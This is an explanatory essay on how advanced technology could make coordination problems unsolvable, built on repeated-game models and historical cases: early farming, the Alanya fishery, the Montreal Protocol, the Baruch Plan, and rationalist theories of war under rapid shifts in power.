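# Coordination problems that advanced technology could make unsolvable

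## What a coordination problem is and how technology could put it out of reach

A coordination problem is a situation in which several parties could all do better by acting together but fail to because they act separately. Suppose two neighbouring states each spend a tenth of their income on weapons aimed at the other. Both would be richer, and no less safe, if both spent half as much, but neither dares to cut spending alone. People have always faced such problems and have solved many of them. Some writers, many of them philosophers and economists interested in the far future, have asked whether those solutions will last, because an agreement that people could reach and enforce today might become impossible as technology advances.

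The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) suspects in *Deep Utopia* that technology could make some coordination problems unsolvable. He writes that some manoeuvres may have to take place before technological progress "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can ...". Daniel S. Smith's review of the book, *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, quotes this line just after a passage in which Bostrom argues that, because land is finite, limits on population would have to hold across borders. Smith comments that technology makes global coordination both easier and harder. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom explained that he had set problems of governance aside in the book to ask what people would do with their lives once those problems were solved. The line about the knots is therefore best read as a conjecture, and the reasons for or against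 it have to come from elsewhere. Game theory is a good source because it explains what holds an agreement together.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the usual remedies

The standard model of a coordination problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or to cheat. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* has two construction firms as its example. Both bid on a city's building projects. A firm can bid high, which keeps margins healthy for both, or bid low and take the contract from its rival. The payoffs, with firm A's first, look like this:

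| | B bids high | B bids low |
|---|---|---|
| A bids high | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A bids low | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by bidding low, whatever B does. If B bids high, A earns 5 instead of 3, and if B bids low, A earns 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both bid low and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had bid high. Neither firm has miscalculated, because a firm that switched to a high bid alone would earn 0 instead of 1.

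In this example, two firms that agree to bid high are a cartel, and the city pays more because they cooperate. A coordination problem is always a problem for particular people, and outsiders may have good reason to hope those people don't solve it.

Game theorists use the narrower term "coordination game" for a milder situation in which the players only need to match, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. Writers on the long-term future use "coordination problem" more broadly, to include harder cases where each party has a standing reason not to cooperate. When there are many parties, economists call this a collective action problem. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi follows the economist Mancur Olson in describing it as a situation where one party gets the whole benefit of an action while a group bears at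 least some of the burden, so everyone does more of it than the group would like. With a public good, one party bears the burden and everyone benefits, so each waits for someone else to provide it.

Societies have several remedies for coordination problems. Parties who deal with each other repeatedly can make future cooperation depend on past cooperation, provided that they can monitor each other and punish cheats. Property rights can divide a shared resource so that whoever damages a part of it bears the loss. Governments can fine cheats. Garrett Hardin, who made the "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968, assumed that only the state could protect a shared resource, either by managing it or by privatising it and enforcing the owners' rights. Elinor Ostrom found that groups often manage shared resources without the state, as one Turkish fishery did. Governments also agreed to limit the chemicals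 that damage the ozone layer, although no higher authority could compel them to. Assadi gives the technical example of the internet's routing protocol, which coordinates a great many network operators although no central authority could force any of them to comply.

### A repeated game, with numbers

Adding numbers to the game makes it clearer how much of this depends on technology. Suppose the two firms face a new project after every round, with no fixed end, and each values the next round's payoff at a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the present one's. A patient firm has a δ close to 1. One can also read δ as the probability of another round, in which case the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or two at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9.

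Suppose each firm bids high until the other bids low, and then bids low forever. A firm earns 3 in every round if it keeps bidding high, but if it cheats, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. The discounted average per round is therefore 3 for bidding high and 5 − 4δ for cheating, so cheating brings no gain when δ is at least 0.5. *Repeated Games* works through the cases δ = 1/4, where a firm that cheats averages 4 and does better than by bidding high, and δ = 3/4, where it averages 2 and does worse.

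This is a small instance of what game theorists call the folk theorem. The chapter proves a version in which players who are patient enough can sustain any pair of average payoffs that they can generate together and that leaves both better off than mutual cheating. The threshold for patience is the gain from cheating once, here 5 − 3, divided by the drop from the cheat's payoff to the punishment payoff, here 5 − 1.

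In that calculation the victim notices the low bid and retaliates in the next round. Suppose instead that the cheat collects 5 for L rounds before anyone finds out. The condition for honesty becomes δ^L ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the condition holds for a lag of six rounds, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53, but not for seven, since 0.9^7 is about 0.48. With a six-round lag, the cheat averages 2.87, only slightly less than the honest firm's 3.

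A different change does more damage. Suppose that a single act of cheating may settle the contest. With probability q the cheat wins for good and gets 5 in every later round; with probability 1 − q the attempt fails and both sides fall back to 1 for ever. Cheating is now worth 5 − 4δ(1 − q), and honesty requires

δ ≥ 0.5 / (1 − q).

If q is 0.25, the parties need a discount factor of at least 0.67, and if q is 0.4, they need at least 0.83. When q reaches 0.5, they need a discount factor of 1, which no party has. Above 0.5, cooperation under this rule fails however much the parties care about the future. Enough patience can in principle make up for any detection lag, but not for a first move that is more likely than not to be decisive.

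Detection lag and the chance of a decisive win also compound. If a cheat goes undetected for L rounds and only then learns whether the win is permanent, the agreement holds when δ^L(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, it holds with either a six-round lag or a 44 per cent chance of a decisive win alone, but a six-round lag combined with just a 6 per cent chance of a decisive win breaks it.

The limit of one half on q is specific to these payoffs. If permanent victory brought 21 a round instead of 5, even perfectly patient parties could tolerate a q of only one tenth. Harsher punishment raises the limit. If victory still brought 5 but a failed attempt brought ruin, say −15 in every later round, the same parties could tolerate a q of nine tenths, which is roughly the logic of nuclear deterrence. The arithmetic shows which quantities an agreement depends on, so that one can ask how a given technology changes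 them, but it is not evidence about actual states or firms.

### How technology can close a solution

A detection lag of twenty rounds requires a discount factor of about 0.97, which is demanding but not absurd. But parties cannot make themselves more patient whenever an agreement requires it. Leaders face elections and die, firms go bankrupt, and the parties cannot simply choose the chance that their relationship will end. A technology that hides cheating for longer can therefore make an agreement fail even though every party still wants it. Technology can also shorten the detection lag. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, expected surveillance and reliable lie detection to make a unified world order easier to build, and expected cryptography to make it harder to build the kinds that depend on strong central control.

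The worry about q is that a first move could become decisive. Assadi imagines that it suddenly becomes easy to block nuclear missiles. If only one nuclear power had the shield, it might be able to conquer the world, even if no one's wealth had changed much beforehand. Cheating would have been pointless under the old balance, but now a single breakthrough could win everything, and a rival who saw the shield coming would have a reason to act before it was finished.

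Technology can also give more people the power to defect. If each party to an agreement has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking it in any given year, the chance that the agreement survives the year is about 90 per cent with ten parties, 37 per cent with a hundred, and almost zero with a thousand. Retaliation also becomes less effective as the number of parties grows. Two firms know which of them undercut the other, but victims in a large group must first identify the defector. If they simply stop cooperating with everyone, they also punish those who kept the agreement.

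Irreversible results remove the second chance that most of the remedies rely on. Ordinarily, people who cheat and get caught are punished, then resume cooperating with a better sense of what others will tolerate. If one violation destroys the shared resource or the other party, there is no later round in which to respond. Even expecting a last round undermines cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma of any fixed length, cooperation fails from the start, a result that Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* takes as given at its opening. Nobody has anything to lose by cheating in the final round. Since both players know this, cooperating in the round before it earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An end that may come at any time is less harmful than one with a date everyone can foresee, because it only lowers δ. A technology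 that one side expects to settle the contest in a particular year would supply such a date. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes a related effect in which powers that foresee defeat by less scrupulous rivals may give up their own restraint well before any rival has overtaken them.

Finally, an agreement can fail because the parties to it change. Bostrom thinks that minds that run on computers and can copy themselves could double in number within days or less, so the parties bound by a treaty might soon be a small minority of those it affects. The original parties can also change while they are still the majority. Assadi points out that competition may alter what the actors want. If it does, people who later stop the competition and choose freely will be choosing with preferences that the competition gave them. Both cases are conjectures about technology that does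 not exist, whereas slow detection and the fear of a decisive first move are familiar from existing arms races.

### What "intractable" can mean

Bostrom wrote in 2005 that some coordination problems may be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers at the top. "Unsolvable", or "intractable", can mean at least three conditions, which call for quite different responses.

A coordination problem may have no stable cooperative arrangement, as in the contractors' game with q at 0.6. Both firms would prefer a lifetime of high bids, but even if they are honest and have excellent lawyers, the agreement fails. Under the rule of permanent retaliation, each firm does better by breaking it. Only a change in the conditions can help, either a harsher penalty or an invention that makes the first move less decisive. A problem can therefore become intractable in this sense and later become tractable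 again.

In other cases, a stable arrangement exists but the parties cannot reach it from their current position. At δ = 0.9, with prompt detection and no decisive first move, permanent high bids are stable, but so is a permanent price war. If each firm expects the other to bid low for ever, a low bid is the best reply in every round. *Repeated Games* includes a proof that players who repeat an equilibrium of the single round, whatever has happened before, are also in equilibrium in the long game. The folk theorem shows that good outcomes can last, but not how to reach them. To leave the price war, both firms must start bidding high together, each confident that the other will. Assadi names two obstacles that stop even rational parties from doing so. They may hold private information about their own strength, so that they cannot agree on what a fair deal would be, or they may face a commitment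 problem, in which a deal that benefits both collapses because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. He also mentions hotheaded leaders and the cost of negotiation.

In the remaining condition, the bad outcome has become permanent. This is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs that can resist change for a very long time, whoever may want it changed. Once the cheat in the game has won for good, the loser has no threats or offers left to make, and the number of people who would prefer the old arrangement no longer matters. We can only speculate about what could make a political order last that long. Bostrom mentions surveillance and mind control. Assadi considers artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Such systems would not age or die, could keep copies of themselves, and could perhaps be reset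 if their goals drifted, so a society that let them enforce its rules might keep one set of values indefinitely.

A single problem can pass from one condition to the next. For ten years, two rivals might be able to agree on a treaty. They might then lose that chance when a new weapon makes the first strike decisive, and lose everything else when one of them strikes. The window is the period in which they could have agreed on the treaty and enforced it. Anyone who claims that a window is closing has to name what is closing it, such as a longer lag, a higher q or a thousand new parties.

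Each of the three conditions differs from a problem merely becoming harder. When the detection lag in the contractors' game grows from one round to six, at δ = 0.9, the average payoff from cheating more than doubles, from 1.4 to 2.87. The firms will want inspectors, and an agreement that used to need no attention will need it constantly. But the payoff from cooperating is still higher, at 3, so the agreement holds. If more money, more diplomats or an attainable increase in patience would be enough to save a bargain, the bargain is difficult, and the metaphor of the knots does not apply to it. Much of the alarm about technology and cooperation is consistent with problems only becoming harder, so each case needs a reason for concluding that the problem has become unsolvable.

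### Singletons and Assadi's three ways out

Bostrom's own answer to problems that many independent powers cannot solve is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. He argues that all singletons can solve global coordination problems. He lists four that he thinks matter most for the future: dangerous arms races, a race to colonise space, the seizure of extreme advantage by one state or group, and evolutionary competition with a terrible outcome. All of these except arms races are still projections.

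A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a global dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading states, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies in space lay within its reach. In the podcast interview, Bostrom guessed that a singleton would most likely come about through the transition to advanced AI, either because one actor gained enough power to impose itself or because the new technology made coordination easier. He found few promising ways to improve coordination today, and remarked that people would probably have used an easy one already.

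He acknowledges that when a state goes wrong, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set it a better example, whereas a singleton has no neighbours. A singleton would remove the intractability of arms races but risk the third kind of intractability, a bad outcome that nobody can undo.

Assadi divides the possible remedies more finely. He writes about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future unless at least one of three conditions held, so he uses the chance that none of them holds as a lower bound on its probability. The conditions are also a reasonable test for other coordination problems.

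World government is the most obvious remedy. Assadi adapts Max Weber's definition of the state and defines a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force over the whole of human civilisation. It could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but that people would rather live without. In the contractors' game, if the city fined every low bid by 3, the high bid would be the better choice in every round, even for contractors without patience or a long memory. A real city would have little reason to do this, since it pays for the work. The remedy would last only as long as the government did. Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have covered a tiny fraction of the time that life on Earth has left.

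In strong multilateral coordination, a group of actors, such as states, jointly stop one another from taking steps that would give the taker an advantage but that none of them wants taken. This is the repeated game at full scale, without an outside enforcer, and it has all the same weaknesses: the lag, the decisive first move and the growing number of actors. Assadi concedes that the line between this and world government is blurred. He is unsure whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or several by Weber's definition.

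If defense has a strong advantage, so that holding what one has is much easier than taking it from someone else, a local authority can ignore the competition and live as it likes without anyone having to agree on anything. In the game, this would remove the dilemma because a firm would gain nothing by undercutting the other. The lone high bidder would keep his 3, and the low bidder would get no more than that. Defensive advantage works against conquest but does little for a shared atmosphere or fish stock, because defenses can't keep out the damage. Assadi designed the whole test for competitive pressure, so it fits other problems unevenly. For example, world government doesn't solve the problem of a tyrant who controls it.

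Bostrom and Assadi disagree about defensive advantage. Bostrom argued in 2004 that only a singleton could rein in a harmful course of evolution. A local power might restrain itself and protect ways of life that it values, but selection would then operate among the powers, and those that cared only about their competitive position would outgrow the rest. Assadi in effect replies that being outgrown need not matter to a power that cannot be dislodged. Bostrom partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that strict enforcement of property rights might limit the gentler power's losses to resources it never owned. He still considers the result a disaster, because the gentler power would hold an ever smaller share of everything as its rivals took whatever had no owner yet. Strong defences would therefore solve the problem for a society content with what it holds, but they would not determine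 who gets the unowned resources.

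## Four earlier problems: farming, a fishery, the ozone layer and the atomic bomb

### Farming

The spread of farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, is Assadi's main historical example of a change that competition caused and nobody chose. A farmed field yields more food than the same area of wild land, so farming societies grew larger than foraging bands and tended to beat them in fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after several thousand years nearly everyone was a farmer. The writer Jared Diamond called this the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it was not a mistake, because no one made the decision.

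The example only works if farming was a worse life than foraging, at least at first. *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (Bowles, 2011) estimates how much food each produced per hour of work, using archaeological evidence and records of more recent foragers and of farmers who had only hand tools and plenty of land. The farmers' hours include husking and grinding grain, which sometimes took half the total, and the work that went into seed and into grain that later spoiled. By this estimate, farming yielded about 1,040 kilocalories an hour and foraging about 1,660. Farmers also wait months for a harvest and depend on a few crops that may all fail in the same year. After adjusting for the delay and risk, farming returned a little under three-fifths as much as foraging. The exact ratio is uncertain because the foraging figures are few and vary widely,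 but most of the likely biases favour farming, since recent farmers have metal tools and much better grain than the first ones had, while recent foragers live mostly on poor land.

Bowles argues that a foraging family could still gain by planting a little, because it gave up only its least productive hours of foraging. A family that mostly farmed had less reason to give up foraging altogether, because the foraging it still did was the most rewarding kind and its next field would be further away or on worse soil. Bowles therefore explains the complete change to farming by its social effects. A few groups lived in places where farming was the better option. Settled life made children easier to raise, so those groups grew. Their stores and livestock were worth stealing, which may have led them to invest in weapons, and with more people and more weapons they could take their neighbours' land.

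Skeletons offer more direct evidence of how people fared. In the 1980s, researchers found that people in many regions became shorter and showed more signs of bone disease after the change to farming, and according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* most later studies agree. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. The usual explanations are a narrower diet, more famine, and infections that spread in crowded settlements where people lived close to their animals. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes impaired growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery, based on measurements of 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe.

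Other researchers think this account is too uniform. Height stayed the same or rose in some regions, including some where people took up wet rice. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that in many places foragers and farmers differed less in body size, diet and disease than the classic studies suggested. Farmers' weaker bones did not necessarily break more often, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*. Early farmers were probably worse off in many places, though not everywhere, and nobody can know how many foragers would have rejected farming if asked.

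Early human groups had no way to reject farming together. An agreement not to farm would have had to include every group near suitable land, most of which had never heard of one another, and last for thousands of years. Any group that broke it would eventually have outnumbered the rest. Once a group had taken up farming, it could not easily go back, because its population had grown too large to live on the wild food on its land. There was therefore no period in which the problem could have been solved.

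### The Alanya fishery

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes how about a hundred fishers shared the inshore waters of Alanya, on the southern coast of Turkey. Most worked in boats with a crew of two or three, and the whole group could meet in one coffeehouse. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. The competition raised everyone's costs, and no crew could tell what it would catch.

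Members of the local cooperative experimented for more than ten years with ways to share the spots before the fishers settled on a system. Every September they listed all the licensed fishers in Alanya, whether or not they belonged to the cooperative. They also listed the usable fishing spots by name, and spaced them so that a net at one would not block the fish from the next. Then they drew lots for starting positions. From September to January, each boat moved one spot east every day. After January, when the migrating fish turned round, it moved one spot west every day until May. Fikret Berkes, in a chapter of *Making the Commons Work*, reports that in 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 spots, two of them excellent and five nearly as good. A boat that had been through all 34 spots had three days for repairs, rest or fishing in deeper water.

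The fishers could enforce the system without inspectors. A crew whose turn it was at one of the best spots was certain to be there early in the morning, so anyone who tried to take it would run into them. Crews were willing to defend their turn by force, and the others backed them because they wanted the same protection when their own turn came. Ostrom writes that there were few violations and that the fishers dealt with them easily at the coffeehouse. They left a signed copy of the list with the mayor and the local police, and the cooperative could point to a national law that gave it authority over "local arrangements", but the state didn't enforce the turns. Ostrom argues that officials could not have designed the system without working on the water for a long time themselves.

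The rotation also weakens the temptation to cheat. *Community-level natural resource management institutions* (Kaivanto, 2018) examines this temptation with game theory. In one example, two fishers choose between a good spot worth 14 and a poor spot worth 6, and they split the catch if they choose the same one. Without a rule, both go to the good spot and get 7 each, although they would catch 20 in total if they used both spots. A single lottery for the whole season would give each fisher an expected catch of 10 before the draw, but the loser would get only 6 at the poor spot and could still get 7 by joining the winner.

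Now suppose the two boats swap places every day, and if either cheats, both go back permanently to crowding the good spot. A boat that cheats on its day at the bad spot gains 1 that day, then gets 7 a day instead of an average of 10. Keeping to the rotation is therefore worthwhile at any discount factor of at least one seventh, whereas the two contractors needed at least one half. Kaivanto adds that under rotation, a boat that refuses to leave a good spot wrongs a different neighbour every day. He also notes that detection is almost immediate and takes no effort at small inshore sites, which would not be true of large sites far offshore.

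Two other Turkish fisheries that Berkes studied failed under the same national laws. Bodrum had six groups of users, including trawlers, sport fishers and charter boats, and no organisation could represent all of them. The Bay of Izmir had more than 700 registered boats and many part-time fishers from the city. By 1983, the more valuable fish had almost disappeared from both places. Alanya, by contrast, had a single group of small boats, and its seabed drops away so steeply that trawlers had little reason to come. Good organisation was not enough in Taşucu. A strong cooperative controlled the bay there from 1970 until 1983, when shrimp trawlers obtained legal permits to enter. Its members' catch fell from 34 tonnes that year to 23 in 1987.

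Alanya's successful system also came under pressure. The number of boats in the rotation rose from 37 in the 1983–84 season to 60 five years later, partly because some owners entered extra boats to get more chances in the draw. The fishers barred anyone without fishing gear, but they had no legal power to turn away anyone with gear and a licence, and the state did not limit the number of licences.

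Technology did more lasting damage to the summer fishery, which the rotation did not cover. By 1985 eight boats carried small echo-sounders to find the rocky outcrops where red snapper live. A fisher could pay for one by selling fifty kilos of the best snapper. Soon many boats had one, and by 1987 the snapper were depleted. Large red snapper are more than ten years old, so their numbers recover slowly. In this small, well-documented case, an invention made a shared resource easier to ruin before its users had agreed on a limit.

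The SES Library's case file *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, last updated in 2025, has no later data on whether the system survived. Alanya is best taken as proof that people can solve such a problem themselves, not that their solution will last. Ostrom (1999) is similarly cautious about commons more widely, noting that users who created their own arrangements sometimes had help from the authorities and that some commons problems have continued unabated.

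### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, posed a problem on a far larger scale. These gases, common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, threatened the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 they agreed to end production and use, with a 1996 deadline for richer countries.

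A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could regulate factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986. It had the means to develop substitutes and could profit from selling them as CFCs disappeared. Refrigerators could run on a different gas, and many uses, such as spray cans, had simple alternatives.

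The negotiators also made it expensive to stay out of the treaty. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that had not joined, so each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Poorer countries received an extra ten years to comply, and from 1991 richer countries paid into a fund that covered the added cost of switching from CFCs. China and India joined only after negotiators had agreed on the fund. The treaty in effect changed the payoffs so that even a country that cared nothing for the ozone layer had reasons to join, and every state eventually did.

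The Montreal Protocol may have succeeded partly because the problem was easier. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the benefits to Americans of cutting CFCs, chiefly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs even if no other country did the same. A country in that position isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because it can act without waiting for others to promise the same and has little to gain by cheating, though it still wants them to join. The treaty is therefore better evidence that trade rules and money can bring in reluctant countries than that rivals who both want to defect can cooperate.

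Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. According to the 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over the Antarctic if countries keep to the rules.

Some producers cheated, and emissions of CFC-11 began to rise after 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Scientists who monitor the atmosphere announced the rise in 2018, and further measurements traced much of it to eastern China. The authorities there tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back. A lag of about six years is long enough to endanger many agreements, but in this case it caused only a modest delay in the ozone layer's recovery, and the cheaper foam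 that the producers gained gave them no power to resist enforcement.

### The atomic bomb

In early 1946 the United States had a handful of atomic bombs and no other country had any. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The committee did not think inspection alone would work, because a country could use much of the same equipment for power or weapons. Under the proposal, any such plant run by a country would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to prove what it was for.

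Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would hand over its knowledge and give up its bombs in stages, as the controls came into force. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before discussing controls, and that the veto remain.

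Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project, then trust a future American government to disarm. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their advantage before they could see what was happening inside a closed country. This was an almost pure commitment problem. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

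The same plan would have been much harder to carry out later. In 1946 inspectors would have had one small stock to account for. By 1955 the Soviet government itself acknowledged that a country could hide weapons material from any inspectors. Countries had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in total in the mid-1980s, and still had about 12,000 in the mid-2020s. They have also made over 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. A 1 per cent error in the accounts could leave 12 tonnes missing, enough for hundreds of bombs at the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of roughly 25 kilograms each. Decades of hostility, and alliances that relied on nuclear threats, added to the difficulty.

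There are good reasons to doubt that 1946 was a lost opportunity. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had already supplied details of the American design. He is unlikely to have given this up for a promise from a rival that already had the weapon. The Senate would probably not have accepted a plan that required the United States to give up the bomb first, and the navy tested two more at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. Better wording on the veto would not have removed these obstacles.

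The sceptics are probably right about the politics. But a technical opportunity did close after 1946, because there would never again be so few bombs and so little material to count. The record doesn't show whether two less hostile governments could have used that opportunity. The Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence that people miss such opportunities, but fairly good evidence that delay can make a verifiable agreement harder to reach.

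Governments later had more success with the smaller aim of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In the mid-2020s nine countries had nuclear weapons. South Africa had dismantled its own, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union.

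The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many never wanted them, and some, such as West Germany and Japan, could rely on American protection instead. The treaty has also had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But most countries have kept their promise not to build a bomb for more than half a century, even though the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

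### What separates the solved cases

Having fewer parties did not always make agreement easier, since about a hundred fishers reached one and two governments could not. A small number helps when it makes the parties easier to identify and watch, as with the producers of CFCs, but it does not make them willing to cooperate. The fishers and the ozone negotiators also had less to lose by trusting someone. A crew that lost a day at a good spot could fish again the next day, and the atmosphere could recover from a few years of illegal CFCs. But a government that disarmed while its rival secretly built a bomb might not get another chance.

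Visibility and reversibility can therefore partly stand in for each other. Members of the Montreal Protocol could tolerate slow detection of violations because the harm was limited and they could respond afterwards. Nuclear weapons inspectors have to detect violations quickly and miss almost none. Substitutes also help, by making the forbidden thing less valuable. Another gas could cool a refrigerator, and for some countries an American security guarantee could replace a national bomb. But in 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had anything it regarded as an equal substitute for the bomb. Foragers who were losing their land to farmers had no substitute for that land either.

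Having more time to solve a problem helps only if people can act on it. Farming took thousands of years to spread, but foragers had no way to organise against it. The Alanya fishers had more than ten years to correct their rules. Governments had thirteen years between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, which they then strengthened several times. Ostrom suggests that some groups fail because outside changes reach them too quickly to adapt to. Baruch and Gromyko had just over three years before the first Soviet test, and they would have needed to get the main terms right the first time.

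## Rivals who cannot trust each other while power shifts fast

The American and Soviet governments of 1946 distrusted each other, but enemies often sign truces and trade agreements, so distrust alone does not explain why rivals fail to reach a deal. Two sides sometimes cannot settle even when both know they would gain by it. Political scientists have studied the reasons most closely in the case of war, and some writers now apply their explanation to the competition between states to build advanced AI.

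### Why rational states fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting destroys value. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 to the stronger state and 0.2 to the weaker one, which leaves 0.2 lost. Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both at least as well off as a war would. Fearon proves that such a range exists under broad conditions. Explaining a war between rational states therefore requires explaining why they didn't agree on such a division beforehand, not just pointing out that no world government prevented the war or that one side expected to win.

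One explanation for war is private information. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Japan's leaders knew far better than Russia's how well the Japanese army would fight. They might have won concessions by convincing the Tsar of their army's strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing the war plan to prove it would have ruined the plan.

The other is the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides agree on who would win. Fearon also considers disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but he finds this explanation for war less convincing because states can usually offer other compensation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, counts these disputes as commitment problems too, since there is still an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting, and the difficulty is getting them to keep it.

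Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. It explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting each side knows the other well. It also doesn't fit the outbreak of war in 1939 well. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants would rather make concessions than fight, but the British government went to war because it had grown more certain of what Hitler wanted.

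In one of the commitment failures Fearon describes, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeating the game doesn't help, just as it didn't help the contractors once the first move was likely to be decisive. For states, no peaceful division is safe once striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, which total 0.2 in the example. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the value of attacking first, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the terms. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

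States may also bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more.

The most important case here is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising rival while it still can. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, whereas the usual explanation is that it fears a later attack. Before 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised to stay moderate in the Balkans, but once stronger it would have had a strong incentive to press for more there. Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

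Powell shows that a single mechanism lies behind all of these cases, namely a large and rapid shift in power. A state that bargains instead of striking first hands the chance of a first strike to its rival. A state that gives up a mountain pass is weaker the next day. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting now, let M₁′ be what the rising state could secure by fighting in the next period, and let the whole stream of benefits be worth 1. Peace then fails when

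δM₁′ − M₁ > 1 − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures how much power shifts in one period, and the right side is the surplus the two states save by not fighting.

### How speed removes the deal

In the earlier example, the declining state now has a 0.7 chance of winning, war still costs each side 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The present period is then worth 0.1 of the whole stream, and all later periods together are worth 0.9.

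Suppose that the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.3 in the next period and stay there. Fighting now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most all of the first period's benefits, worth 0.1. After that, the rival need only offer what the weakened state could get by fighting, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is worth nine tenths as much today, or 0.18. The best available peace is therefore worth 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, less than half as much as war. The rising state would willingly promise more, but nobody could enforce the promise.

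If the chance instead falls by 0.04 a period, it takes ten periods to reach 0.3. In the second period the declining state could still get 0.66 − 0.1 = 0.56 by fighting, so the best first-period peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.604. That is slightly more than 0.6, so a bargain exists. The table adds two cases.

| Fall in the declining state's chance of winning, from 0.7 | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace |
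|---|---|---|
| 0.4 at once | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.08 a period for five periods | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| 0.04 a period for ten periods | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| 0.05 at once, and no further | 0.6 | 0.595 |

The speed of a shift in power can matter more than its size. Rivals can still reach a deal if one side's power falls by 0.4 over ten periods, but not if it falls by 0.05 all at once.

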